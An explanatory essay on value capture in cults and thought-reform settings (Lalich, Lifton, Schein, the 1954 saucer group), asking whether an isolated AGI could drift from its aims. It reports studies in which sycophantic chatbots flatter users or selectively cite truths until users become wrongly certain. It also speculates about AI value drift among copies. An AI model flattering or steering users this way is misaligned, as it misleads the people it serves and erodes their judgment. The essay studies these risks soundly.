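# How cults and other closed groups replace their members' values, and whether an isolated AGI could go the same way

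## What value capture means and how a closed group can produce it

A high-control group regulates its members' contacts, information, time and beliefs far more than ordinary associations do. Such groups may be religious, political or psychological, and most people would call them cults. According to *Clinical Update Cults* in Psychiatric Times, some scholars of religion now prefer "new religious movement", while many mental health professionals, who are more likely to meet people harmed by these groups, are comfortable with "cult". Some members come to want things they would earlier have rejected. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. If such a system reasoned mainly alone, or among copies of itself, it might lose its original aims in a comparable way.

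Janja Lalich, later a sociologist of cults, joined one of these groups in San Francisco in the mid-1970s after a friend invited her to a study group on radical literature. The study group turned out to be a front for the Democratic Workers Party, a communist organisation led by a former professor, Marlene Dixon. Lalich told 1News in *I told women to get abortions* (2024) that she had wanted social justice and an end to sexism and racism. She rose into Dixon's inner circle and worked 20-hour days, seven days a week. As a leader she expelled members, told women to get abortions and broke up families. According to *The Power of Cults*, on her website, the party controlled her income and ordered her to take a new name, burn her belongings and spy on new members.

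When Lalich's mother was dying, the party refused Lalich leave. Her mother came to San Francisco and died in the house Lalich shared with other members. Lalich borrowed money and arranged the funeral against the leadership's wishes, and when she returned, the party put her on trial for placing her mother ahead of the revolution. She stayed for about four more years and sometimes wished for a fatal car crash as a way out. While Dixon was away in Bulgaria, members began to talk to one another about the state they were in, voted to expel her, and dissolved the party.

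### Value capture, compliance and changed belief

Value capture happens when the aims of a group, leader or doctrine replace what someone cares about for its own sake. Lalich describes something like this in her early years in the party, when she thought its actions were right. Her last years look more like compliance, which means doing what the group demands without sharing its aims. By then she had no friends outside the party, no money and nowhere to go. This is the exit cost, the total of what a member loses by leaving, and it can keep people in a group long after they stop believing in it.

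A member may also act differently because her beliefs about the facts have changed, while her aims stay the same. If she has always cared about her family and becomes convinced that a flood will drown the city in December, she will take her children out of school in November.

All of these people can look the same from outside until circumstances change. Compliance stops when the pressure is removed, and conduct based on a factual mistake stops when the mistake is corrected. Value capture outlasts both changes, at least for a time, because the member now judges the group by standards that the group supplied.

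The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term more narrowly in *Value Capture* (2024), mainly for people who adopt an institution's simplified metrics as their own values. In one of his examples, a couple on a long-planned European holiday refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. His larger example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that prospective law students had come to rely on published rankings instead of asking what kind of legal education they wanted.

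Nguyen's formal definition has three conditions. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; some larger context presents an explicit, usually simplified expression of a value; and that expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the relevant domain. The expression can be a metric, but in high-control groups it can also be a slogan or the leader's will. Nguyen explicitly counts the case of someone "brainwashed" into a value (scholars dispute the use of that word for cults). A convert who takes up a teaching and then reworks it to suit her own life does not meet the definition.

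### How a group closes

Isolation makes a group harder to leave. It also cuts off outside correction, meaning evidence, criticism or disapproval from people who do not depend on the group and can make it change course. Lalich had lost everyone outside the party by the time Dixon's conduct began to trouble her, and the party told members that anyone who left would die in the street as a dirty communist.

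Information control narrows what members hear. *Thought-Reform System* (2024), on Lalich's website, lists the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's eight themes of thought reform, the first of which is the control of all communication. Taken far enough, this control produces a closed information environment, in which nearly everything a person hears comes from inside the group or from herself. A group can also withhold information from some of its own members. In the Democratic Workers Party, members of the outer rings knew nothing of the drunkenness and gun-waving that Lalich saw at the top.

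Escalating commitment is a series of growing demands in which each step makes the next harder to refuse. Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, traces one such series in Heaven's Gate, the Californian group in which thirty-nine people killed themselves in 1997. Recruits first came to a public meeting about spaceships and salvation. Then they left their homes and families. From April 1976 they lived under a regime called "the Class", which required them to keep periods of silence, wear hoods over their faces and report to a central post every twelve minutes. The group shrank by at least half when the Class began, and sceptics continued to leave or be thrown out. Some of what looks like deepening conviction in such a group is therefore the result of losing the people most likely to object.

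Charismatic authority, in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, is power that rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional personal gifts, whether or not the leader has them. Followers may let such a person decide what is right as well as what is true. The two leaders of Heaven's Gate seldom needed to give a direct order. They would explain what they thought or intended to do and tell followers to decide for themselves, when everyone knew the expected answer. Lalich calls this an illusion of choice, and it helps explain how a member can experience obedience as her own decision.

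Groups can close in different ways, which affects what might reopen them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2018) reserves "epistemic bubble" for a setting that lacks relevant outside voices, perhaps by accident. A person who gets all her news from like-minded friends is in one, and a single good conversation with a stranger may be enough to get her out. In an echo chamber, members may hear outside voices clearly but distrust them because the group has discredited people for being outsiders. Exposure to outside voices then does little good and can do harm.

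Nguyen illustrates the harm with an imaginary cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of all outsiders, and that these outsiders will call the group a cult. When an outsider eventually does, the leader's prediction has come true, and followers have a reason to trust him more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this tactic of discrediting criticism in advance "evidential preemption". A belief system built on it is a self-sealing doctrine, in which every objection or failed prediction counts as further proof.

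Agreement inside the group can mislead as well. Nguyen imagines the followers of a Guru Jane who repeat whatever she tells them. A hundred such followers provide no more evidence than one, just as a second copy of the same newspaper adds nothing to the first. He allows that borrowed opinions can still carry weight. Most scientists accept climate change on the word of specialists, and their agreement counts as evidence because they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust.

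### Ten favourable reports

A group can move a recruit's beliefs a long way using only true statements. Suppose that she gives its doctrine a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears members report on their experience. If the doctrine is true, 80% of honest reports will be favourable; if it is false, 40% will. Each favourable report is then twice as likely if the doctrine is true, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to double the odds each time. After ten independent favourable reports the odds are

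(1/9) × 2¹⁰ = 1024/9,

or about 99%.

Another recruit hears the same ten reports, but she knows that the group passes on only favourable ones and has so many members that at least ten would exist whether or not the doctrine was true. Since she would have heard ten favourable reports in both cases, they give her no evidence about the doctrine, and she stays at 10%.

Few real recruits know this much, but even a slight suspicion has a large effect. Suppose she starts with a 1% suspicion that the group filters out all unfavourable reports. An honest group would produce ten favourable reports in a row about 11% of the time if its doctrine were true and about once in 10,000 times if it were false, while a filtering group would produce them every time. The unbroken run of good news is therefore evidence of filtering, and her confidence in the doctrine ends near 56% instead of the 99% she would reach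 with no suspicion. If she starts with a 50% suspicion, her confidence ends near 11%, so a group that wanted to persuade her would do better to let some bad news through.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines partial filters of roughly this kind. It simulates a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule about a yes-or-no question. In each round she voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence. With some fixed probability it gives whatever reply best supports her opinion, true or false; otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random. She assumes the reply is impartial and updates her belief. In 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of flattery, she almost never became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer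 when the chatbot was impartial. She did so significantly more often once a tenth of the replies were flattering, and in half of all conversations when every reply was.

They then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the damage but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. The second remedy was to warn the user how the flattery worked, though she still had to infer its strength from the conversation. A warned user went wrong much less often, but she was still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were flattering. Above 50% the risk fell, because heavy flattery is easy to detect. Selected truths are harder to detect than inventions, and when the chatbot used only truths, the warned user's risk kept rising with the level of flattery. A recruit therefore needs a fair idea of how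 strong a filter is, as well as knowing that it exists.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a compatible theoretical result: examples chosen to fit a person's current guess make her more confident in it but bring her no closer to the truth. They also asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of the participants who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to an unmodified version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A more direct test showed a weaker effect. Participants found the rule in 8.4% of cases when the examples were picked to confirm their guess and in 14.1% when they were picked to contradict it, a difference that could be due to chance. The task also took about five minutes and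 had nothing at stake, so the conditions were very different from those of a decade in a party.

A doctrine also differs from a flatterer in that it pushes every member in the same direction, while flattery strengthens whatever the listener already leans towards. In the simulation where users received only flattering replies, some became certain of the right answer and others of the wrong one, and those who were right had no better reason for their certainty.

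### From changed beliefs to changed values

So far, nobody's values have changed. In the usual model of rational choice, a person weighs how likely each outcome is and how much she cares about it, and filtered evidence changes only her estimates of likelihood. If her values are intact but her beliefs are badly wrong, she may still do terrible things, but she will be horrified when she learns the facts. Chandra and colleagues model only beliefs, so a change in values needs another explanation.

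Nguyen's account of proxies explains part of how value capture happens. A man who wants to be healthy may count his steps, provided that every few months he asks whether counting has made him healthier and gives it up if it has not. Health is still his goal. Capture begins when he stops checking and judges his success by the count alone. High-control groups give members many reasons to stop checking. A 20-hour day leaves no time for it, asking the question is treated as disloyal, and everyone within reach gives the same answer. A recruit who began by believing that the party was the best route to justice may, after some years, treat the party's interest as the thing that matters. Praise and shame can also directly change what members want, without any argument. Members of the Democratic Workers Party spent much of their time sitting in circles and criticising one another for what remained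 of their "bourgeois background".

This is a plausible route, though laboratory studies of five-minute games cannot show that people take it. Nguyen distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people come to describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they keep the old words but apply them by an outside standard in each practical case. Lalich's years in the party look mostly like application capture. She would presumably have named social justice as her aim throughout, but the party came to decide what social justice required. She could still condemn the party by the value that had led her to join. When the leadership objected to her going to the funeral, she asked herself whether this was the better world she was killing herself to build, but she went back to the party anyway.

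Value drift is the broader term for gradual change in what a person or AI system aims at, whether or not anyone intends it. It can happen without a leader or doctrine. People's values drift over an ordinary lifetime, often for the better, so a change in values alone is not evidence of capture.

### Four questions for any case

Because captured, compliant and misinformed members can behave alike, a claim of value capture needs answers to four questions.

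- **What did members value before?** Some recruits already wanted much of what the group wanted, and the group then changed them less than their later conduct suggests.
- **How closed was the group?** This is a matter of degree. Lalich (2025), in *Cultic Characteristics*, places cults on a continuum of influence and control, with effects that range from somewhat benign to dangerous.
- **What did they value at its height?** Records from the time, and choices that members made when nobody was watching, are better evidence than later recollection.
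- **What remained once outside contact returned?** Compliance should lapse quickly. Captured values should take longer to fade, if they fade at all.

For Lalich, the first two questions have fairly clear answers: she wanted social justice, and the inner circle was very closed. The third is harder to answer because her accounts are hard to reconcile. In *The Violent Outcomes of Ideological Extremism*, she describes more than ten years as a true believer, but she told 1News that she had wanted to get out for four years. Afterwards she asked herself how she had become that person, and she needed about five years and a good therapist to recover fully. This suggests a deep change that outside contact slowly undid. However, the evidence is one person's testimony, given decades later, and she has built a scholarly career on explaining what happened to her.

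The same questions apply to AI systems, but a few terms need defining first. A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one fragment at a time. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, set by training. They hold the model's lasting knowledge and dispositions, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Its context is the text it is currently working from, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own earlier output. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search, run programs or send messages over many steps towards a goal. Copies are separate running instances of the same model. They share training and therefore tend to share errors, so their agreement may be worth little more than that of Guru Jane's followers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context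 Updating?* (2026) points out that models use information in their context to revise their answers even when it contradicts their prior knowledge. The distinction between context and weights matters for the fourth question, because a change that exists only in the context disappears when someone clears the context, while a change that further training has made to the weights persists into the next conversation.

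## Thought reform in Chinese prisons and colleges in the 1950s

Lifton drew his eight themes from interviews he held in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with people who had left mainland China. The new Communist government there had tried to remake their beliefs in tightly closed settings, a process it called *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, or "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) finds that every version of it combined confession, in which a person exposes and renounces the evil in his past and present, with re-education, which remakes him as a good Communist.

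Americans called thought reform "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter took from the Chinese slang *hsi nao*, "wash brain". The psychologist Edgar Schein notes in *Brainwashing* that people stretched the word to cover any technique for manipulating someone against his will or without his knowledge. Lifton distrusted the word because it suggested magical, irresistible control of the mind, which he did not find. The officials thought of their work as medicine. Mao Zedong had compared it in 1942 to removing an appendix, and some prisons were called hospitals for ideological reform.

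### Forty interviews

Lifton's twenty-five Western subjects had all been in Chinese prisons. Thirteen were missionaries, and the rest included businessmen, journalists, two physicians and a sea captain. Hong Kong newspapers announced the released prisoners' arrivals, and Lifton approached them through people they trusted. He usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each, often within days of release, before they had time to rearrange their memories. His fifteen Chinese subjects had gone through universities or schools for political re-education called "revolutionary colleges". He saw some of them for more than a year, and needed an interpreter with eleven.

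The two groups support different conclusions because their members left the mainland for different reasons. The government expelled the Westerners when international politics made it convenient, whether or not reform had worked, so they were not simply the people it had failed to change. Most of the Chinese had chosen to leave, often because they had reacted badly to reform, and anyone it had won over was probably still on the mainland. For both groups, the main evidence of what people valued beforehand is their own memory. Lifton's descriptions are better evidence than his explanations, because he explained each response by the subject's childhood, along psychoanalytic lines, when he already knew what the response had been.

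### Dr. Vincent

Charles Vincent, as Lifton calls him, was a French doctor in his early fifties who had practised in China for twenty years. He was not interested in politics. Some of his patients were Communist officials, and he had ignored several warnings from his embassy to leave. One afternoon in Shanghai, five men with revolvers arrested him in the street. They put him in an eight-by-twelve-foot cell with eight Chinese prisoners, who were all well advanced in their own reform and hoped to earn an earlier release by reforming him.

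Vincent's cellmates sat him in the middle of the floor and took turns shouting that he was a spy. This was a "struggle", which they described as helping him confess. A judge then questioned him for ten hours. When Vincent said he was innocent, the judge replied that the government never arrested an innocent man. This reasoning was self-sealing, because it made any denial a further offence. Guards handcuffed his wrists behind his back and chained his ankles, so he had to eat from a bowl using only his mouth. His cellmates told him he could end this by being sincere.

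By the end of the second day Vincent could think only about the chains, and he invented an American spy ring. The judge rejected the story because its details did not fit together. Vincent then tried telling everything, and recited conversations with friends from the previous twenty years. Nobody let him sleep for eight days and nights. He came to agree to any number the judge proposed. If the judge suggested that he had passed on a hundred pieces of intelligence, Vincent said he had. Over the following weeks he listed everyone he knew in China, and the lists turned into denunciations.

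After about two months the judge began to teach Vincent "the people's standpoint", from which there is no difference between news, information and intelligence. Vincent had once told an American journalist, a friend and patient, that horses pulled the Communist army's artillery. He now had to write that he had given military intelligence to a spy. Then, without warning, the guards took off his chains. The judge offered him a seat and said that the government regretted his difficulties. Vincent later balked at something in the confession three times, and each time the guards chained him again for two or three days.

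The prisoners then studied for ten to sixteen hours a day. One read aloud from a Communist text, and the others took turns giving their opinions and criticising everyone else's. A man who voiced no "wrong thoughts" for a week was assumed to be resisting. Vincent began by repeating the views he knew counted as correct, and over some months he came to judge himself by them. He still had doubts, and told Lifton that he had accepted the views to avoid trouble: "You are not absolutely convinced, but you accept it." By his third year he was giving French lessons to other prisoners and holding medical classes. Officials then filmed him signing his confession, sentenced him to the three years he had already served, and put him on a ship to Hong Kong.

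### Guilt, kindness and Schein's three stages

Lifton divides this process into twelve psychological steps, which begin with an assault on identity (Vincent's captors told him that he was not really a doctor) and end with rebirth and release. The sudden kindness partway through contributed as much to Vincent's reform as the chains did. His captors still demanded a confession, but he could now see how to satisfy them, so he had a reason to cooperate. Father Luca, an Italian priest, got a rest after a month but no guidance. When he asked the judge to show him the way to be sincere, guards fractured several of his vertebrae.

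The step that comes closest to changing a person's values is what Lifton calls logical dishonouring. In one example, an instructor asked a priest whether he believed that people should serve others, and the priest said he did, because it was his creed. The instructor then asked whether he had kept a servant at the mission, which he had, and who had made his bed and swept his floor. The instructor concluded that the priest had not lived up to his doctrine very well.

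The priest still held his value, and the criticism had some force. The officials then supplied a theory that blamed every such failing on imperialism and offered Communism as the cure. Someone who accepted it could go on valuing service while the Party decided what counted as service, which is what Nguyen means by application capture.

In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) studied American civilians imprisoned by the Chinese Communists and divided thought reform into three stages. Unfreezing weakens whatever has kept a person's beliefs stable. During changing, he adopts new beliefs, often from the people around him. During refreezing, the new beliefs become part of his habits and relationships, which helps them last. Vincent's sleepless weeks fit unfreezing, and changing began when leniency gave him a reason to learn from his cellmates. Refreezing had hardly begun when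 the ship took him away from everyone who shared his new outlook.

Lifton and Schein disagreed about what changes first. Lifton thought the attack on identity came first and the damage it did led to new beliefs. Schein and his colleagues held that people's view of themselves changed only after their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour had changed. Vincent's history can support either account. He played the part of a criminal long before he felt like one, which fits Schein's account, but his captors had also been attacking his identity since the first night by telling him who he really was.

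Schein called the whole process coercive persuasion. In a passage that the Cult Education Institute reproduces, he described it as "unusually intense and prolonged persuasion" that prisoners could not avoid. On this view, the persuasion was of a familiar kind, and the prison differed from other settings because nobody could leave.

### The revolutionary colleges

Thought reform was aimed mainly at the Chinese themselves, and most of them went through it outside prison, in universities, offices and labour organisations. There, exhortation and moral appeal largely took the place of the chains and interrogation used in prisons. In the colleges, fellow students did most of the watching, criticising and shaming. Vincent's cellmates had also carried out most of his daily re-education, but they were backed by guards and were trying to earn their own release.

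Lifton (1956), in *Thought Reform of Chinese Intellectuals*, judged shame to be a more important sanction than guilt in this all-Chinese version. He used guilt to mean the expectation of punishment, and shame to mean the expectation of humiliation and exclusion. Officials can punish a student, but exclusion depends largely on classmates. One of the first people Lifton met in Hong Kong was a young woman whose fellow students at a university in Peking had turned on her as a group. She was still shaken by their hatred, yet she wondered whether she had been selfish to leave.

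The colleges also aimed to leave students no private thoughts. George Chen, one of the Chinese subjects, had encountered the argument that society was now so enlightened that keeping an idea to oneself was out of date. Another, a Mr. Hu, struggled over whether to give in, and the struggle came to be centered on what he was still keeping secret. Outside the colleges, students publicly denounced their parents, violating one of the strongest duties in Chinese culture, and professors rewrote their academic books from a Marxist standpoint.

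### The eight themes

Lifton offers his eight themes as a test that anyone can apply to any group, whether or not it physically confines its members. Expert witnesses later used his work in lawsuits about religious groups, and he applied it himself in a study of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo.

*Milieu control* is the control of all communication, including, as far as possible, what a person says to himself. Vincent's cellmates noted down his words, movements and expressions for the officials, and in Hong Kong he still felt that someone was studying his face to find out what was going on inside him. Lifton thought this use of people to watch each other reached deeper than the two-way screens in George Orwell's novel *1984*. *Mystical manipulation* means arranging events from above so that they seem to arise naturally and to serve a higher purpose. For example, one priest was brought before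 the judges on Christmas Day and found the room full of sunlight, with no guard or secretaries. The judges wanted a really good confession, and they offered him tea and cigarettes. He said his own mother could not have been kinder.

The *demand for purity* sorts everything, even a prisoner's smallest habits, into good and evil. Vincent's cellmates accused him of draining the blood of the people when he drank too much water, and of imperialist expansion when he took up too much room in his sleep. The *cult of confession* relieves the resulting guilt, but only briefly. After two years Vincent was still adding new crimes to his list, because a longer list proved that he trusted the people.

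A *sacred science* is a doctrine that claims to be both the final morality and an exact science, so its critics are considered both wicked and ignorant. When Vincent once asked why China had not confiscated all capitalist property, as the Soviet Union had, his cellmates had to explain until he was convinced. He had the right to call an inspector if he was not, but he never would have done so, because another struggle might follow. *Loading the language* replaces thought with stock phrases. One was "help," and Luca noticed early on that helping a man meant maltreating him.

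Under *doctrine over person*, people must trust the doctrine more than their own memories. Vincent remembered mentioning the price of shoes to an acquaintance. In his confession, this became economic espionage for an American military attaché. The *dispensing of existence* lets the group decide who has a right to exist. An official told one prisoner that there were two roads, one to life and one to death, and that the government's road led to life. When his cellmates pressed him for his thoughts, Hans Barker, an elderly Belgian bishop, joked bleakly that he did not exist and therefore could not have any.

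### After release

In Hong Kong, Vincent's opinions changed depending on who he was with. At dinner with a wealthy Chinese merchant, whom he took for a Communist sympathiser, he recited his crimes and said he felt guilty. The next morning he wrote to his wife denying all of them, and at lunch he denied them again to some Jesuits he knew well. He explained that he was on one side when he felt safe and jumped to the other when he did not. This looks like compliance in a man who could not yet tell whether the pressure had stopped.

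Small facts also affected him. His teachers had told him that his country was making no progress, and then he saw one of its new air-conditioned steamers in the harbour. For some days he missed the prison, where people at least finished their discussions, but by the last interviews he was condemning his captors outright. He never answered Lifton's later letters.

Lifton classed fifteen of the twenty-five Westerners as obviously confused, like Vincent and Luca. Eight were apparent resisters, who came out denouncing the prisons, and two were apparent converts. Three or four years later he visited or wrote to many of them. Most of those whose later lives he describes had returned to roughly their earlier outlook, and several were more hostile to Communism than they had been on release.

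The clearest exception was Father Simon, a French Jesuit and the most complete convert Lifton met. Three and a half years after his release, he called his imprisonment one of the best periods of his life and said he had accepted all of his captors' views on politics and economics. He and his captors had reached a "deadlock" on religion, so he kept the faith on which he had built his life.

Jane Darrow, a Canadian teacher and the daughter of missionaries, was the other convert he studied closely. She left prison determined not to mention the chains, and praised it to reporters as a place where "new people are made". At home she talked for many hours with an older woman, who listened and occasionally pointed out an inconsistency. She also saw a former prisoner who remained wholly convinced. Her view of her reform depended largely on which of the two she was talking to. Later she grew more critical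 of the Chinese government, but felt like a traitor when she criticised it.

Darrow had wanted social reform before her arrest, so the Party's stated aims were already close to hers. Her parents had demanded what she called "iron-clad honesty". Most prisoners could pretend to hold progressive views and feel clever about it, but Darrow despised herself for pretending, and she came to mean more and more of what she said. If Lifton reads her correctly, a strong conscience can make a person easier to convert when she has to recite a doctrine all day, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

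The resisters' accounts should also be read with caution. Barker got through the study sessions by silently substituting God for "the state" and his Christians for "the people." He kept his distance from his cellmates because he feared friendship would weaken him. But he eventually agreed to a compromise confession, which was somewhat exaggerated and mainly about his own conduct. Some years later, he astonished another former prisoner by saying he had not confessed anything.

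### American prisoners of the Korean War

American soldiers captured in Korea went through a weaker version of thought reform. *Coercive Persuasion* leaves them out of its analysis, but Schein had already studied them. According to The Military Psychologist (2023), he and others carried out nearly 4,000 psychological assessments of returning prisoners. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) summarises the method, which was escalating commitment. The Chinese asked a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to share the list in a discussion group or on the radio. Schein found that most men collaborated at one time or another, through acts that seemed trivial to them, and only a few never did.

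Hardly any American prisoners in the Korean War changed sides. Korean War Educator gives figures of 7,140 captured, 4,418 returned and 21 who refused repatriation, which is about one in 210 of the survivors. Most of the others died in captivity. Military sources cited by PBS (2004) put the deaths at about 38% of all American prisoners. Two more men refused repatriation at first but changed their minds, according to the caption to a press photograph, *Former POWs say ‘Down with McCarthyism’*. Most of the 21 eventually went back to the United States, according to another caption, *Five U.N. soldiers defect to China*.

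Refusing to go home is a poor measure of conversion. Some of the 21 Americans who refused were African Americans who did not want to return to racial discrimination, as the caption *Former U.S. POWs walk through North Korean town* points out, while others agreed with their captors about communism. Far more prisoners refused on the other side. Anzac Portal's *Other prisoners* reports that about 22,600 communist prisoners declined to return home, and *The Hijacked War* finds that two-thirds of about 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan instead. If refusals measured indoctrination, the United Nations camps would have been much better at it than the Chinese ones. A prisoner's choice also depended on what awaited him at home and on his fellow prisoners. In the United Nations camps, prisoners who wanted to go back often fought with those who did not.

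### Compliance and what outlasted it

The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* distinguishes three possible results of Russian and Chinese methods: false confessions, compliant behaviour and apparent conversion. Confessions and compliance were common and conversion was rare. Near-total control may therefore have mostly produced compliance, which fits at least the Korean War prisoners fairly well.

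Acting explains the civilians less well. A man who has only been acting should not be confused once he is safe, yet fifteen of the twenty-five were. Luca was sure that he had heard a fellow priest walk past his cell, and even confessed to coughing to attract the man's attention. He gave up the belief only when people in Hong Kong told him that the priest had never been arrested. Darrow, in a missionary household with no officials present, felt guilty towards her jailers for merely thinking of giving the press a fuller account. Her guilt was closer to value capture than Luca's factual mistake was, since she was still judging herself by her captors' standards. It wore off slowly and only in part.

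Lifton's sample probably leaves out many of the people who changed most. He met two apparent converts in Hong Kong who refused to discuss their experiences, and he heard of two more. Chinese students whom the colleges had won over had little reason to leave China, and they went on living among people who had learned the same doctrine. The Westerners returned to families, churches and newspapers that expected them to recant. Their recovery is good evidence that most of the change depended on the prison to sustain it, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened had they stayed in China.

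Even people who rejected the politics of thought reform sometimes kept some of its habits after returning home. Mr. Kallmann, a German merchant who found the Communist world "beyond human dignity", introduced evenings of criticism and self-criticism for his wife and children under the slogan "The Democratic Family". At first the children confessed frankly, and one admitted to sitting on the toilet to avoid drying the dishes. They soon stopped attending because they had too much homework.

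Father Vechten, a Dutch priest, said that prison had left him with an "increased guilt consciousness", and he expected the same of others. When a colleague blamed his bat for a bad shot at table tennis, Vechten joked that a Chinese prison would teach him which faults were his own. But other priests already found Vechten too preoccupied with guilt. He also thought that he had become more optimistic about people, and Luca found that he now spoke more easily in public. It is hard to say how much of this came from thought reform. Vechten had worried about sin since he was eighteen, and three years in prison could have changed him whatever his captors taught.

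## The flying-saucer group of 1954 and its failed prophecy

Dorothy Martin's followers had never left home, unlike the Westerners Lifton interviewed, who lost most of what prison had taught them once they returned. Martin was a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, who believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages she reported in 1954, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would collect the believers, and perhaps a few others, the day before.

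Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The Laugheads had once been Christian missionaries in Egypt, but they had taken up flying saucers and the occult before they met Martin. They passed on her teachings at meetings in their house in East Lansing. Many of the people who came had already explored similar ideas, and Martin mostly added a date for her prophecy, so few of them had to give up an old outlook to join.

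The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter found the group through a newspaper story and joined it with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. On 20 December they waited with the others in Martin's house. Members had practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed all metal from their clothes. Martin sent everyone out to the back yard several times to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members took this "Christmas message" to the newspapers themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols and waited for the saucers, which again did not come.

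### What the psychologists claimed

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) explains these events by what Festinger called cognitive dissonance. A person who notices that two of his beliefs conflict, or that he has acted against what he believes, feels discomfort and tries to reduce it. After a failed prophecy, he could do so by giving up the belief. But if he has lost his job over it, he must then accept that he lost the job for nothing. He could also reduce the discomfort by winning converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

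According to *When Prophecy Fails*, a belief should grow stronger after events refute it only if five conditions are met. The believer must hold the belief with deep conviction and must have done something for its sake that is hard to undo. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and events must then refute it in a way he recognises. He must also have other believers around him.

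According to the book, the group met these conditions and behaved as predicted. It avoided publicity and made little effort to recruit before the predicted flood date, but afterwards it courted reporters and lectured visitors. Committed followers who faced the failure together kept their faith, while those who faced it alone mostly lost it. Even on the book's own account, this is weak evidence that being together sustained their belief, since the people who had gathered at Martin's house were already the most committed. The book nevertheless applied the theory to much larger movements, and implied that it might explain the missionary zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion.

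### Recruiting before the flood date

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checks this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the saucer magazines of the time. He concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it.

Kelly's first evidence comes from the months before December. The book says that Charles Laughead sent an announcement of the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and that apparently none of them printed it. But Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. The magazine also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. As early as April, Martin had written down instructions from the aliens to spread the news and gather followers. The police had noticed her work with local high-school students, and parents' groups objected to her contact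 with children. The researchers' own notes describe Laughead and others "working, pounding, and forcing" to persuade five teenage boys that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

Kelly also compares two visits that the book treats differently. In early December a man came to the door selling cemetery plots, and Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as vigorous recruiting.

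By 18 December the saucers had already failed to arrive once, so the sergeant's visit could count as a response to disappointment. The instructions from April can't be explained this way. The autumn letters could be, if still earlier disappointments are counted, but a group that expects visitors from space is often disappointed, so almost any recruiting would then fit the theory.

### Brother Henry

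Kelly's most damaging evidence is about the observers. Almost from the start, Martin believed that Riecken was someone of great spiritual importance. She called him Brother Henry, and shortly before the predicted date of the flood she told him he was the favourite son of "the Most God". Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had had any message to give it.

Other observers supplied Martin with false evidence. Liz Williams introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin retold this story and one from another observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her teaching. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their assistants made up about a third of the membership.

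On the night itself, Martin first produced a different message to explain why no saucer had come. Riecken mocked it as "pretty dense" and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied at length that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside, apparently overjoyed, and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened as soon as she saw Riecken and started writing the Christmas message.

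Riecken admits in his notes that he "precipitated" a scene inside the house, but that is less than admitting he caused the message. Even so, given the order of events, no one can know what Martin would have done without him. Although Riecken prompted Laughead's speech, it is better evidence than the message because the losses Laughead described were real. The university had dismissed Laughead shortly before for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

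Afterwards Riecken told members that he was the "earthly verifier", whose task was to compare their accounts with what the space beings already knew, and interviewed them in that role. He also put a magical seal on a box of Martin's private papers and gave the box to Don Salzman, a paid observer. The book describes a believer called Mark who wanted some documents from the box but would not break the seal, and presents this as an example of lasting faith. Kelly thinks Riecken and his coauthors made the story up. Of the discrepancies he reports, this one is the hardest to attribute to honest bias.

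### What became of the belief

Marsh Ray, one of the observers, joined the group on Christmas Day and saw no sign of recruiting. Members were waiting for guidance and begged him for it. In 1955 Martin told the editor of the saucer magazine *The Saucerian* that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to the editor that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a coming disaster.

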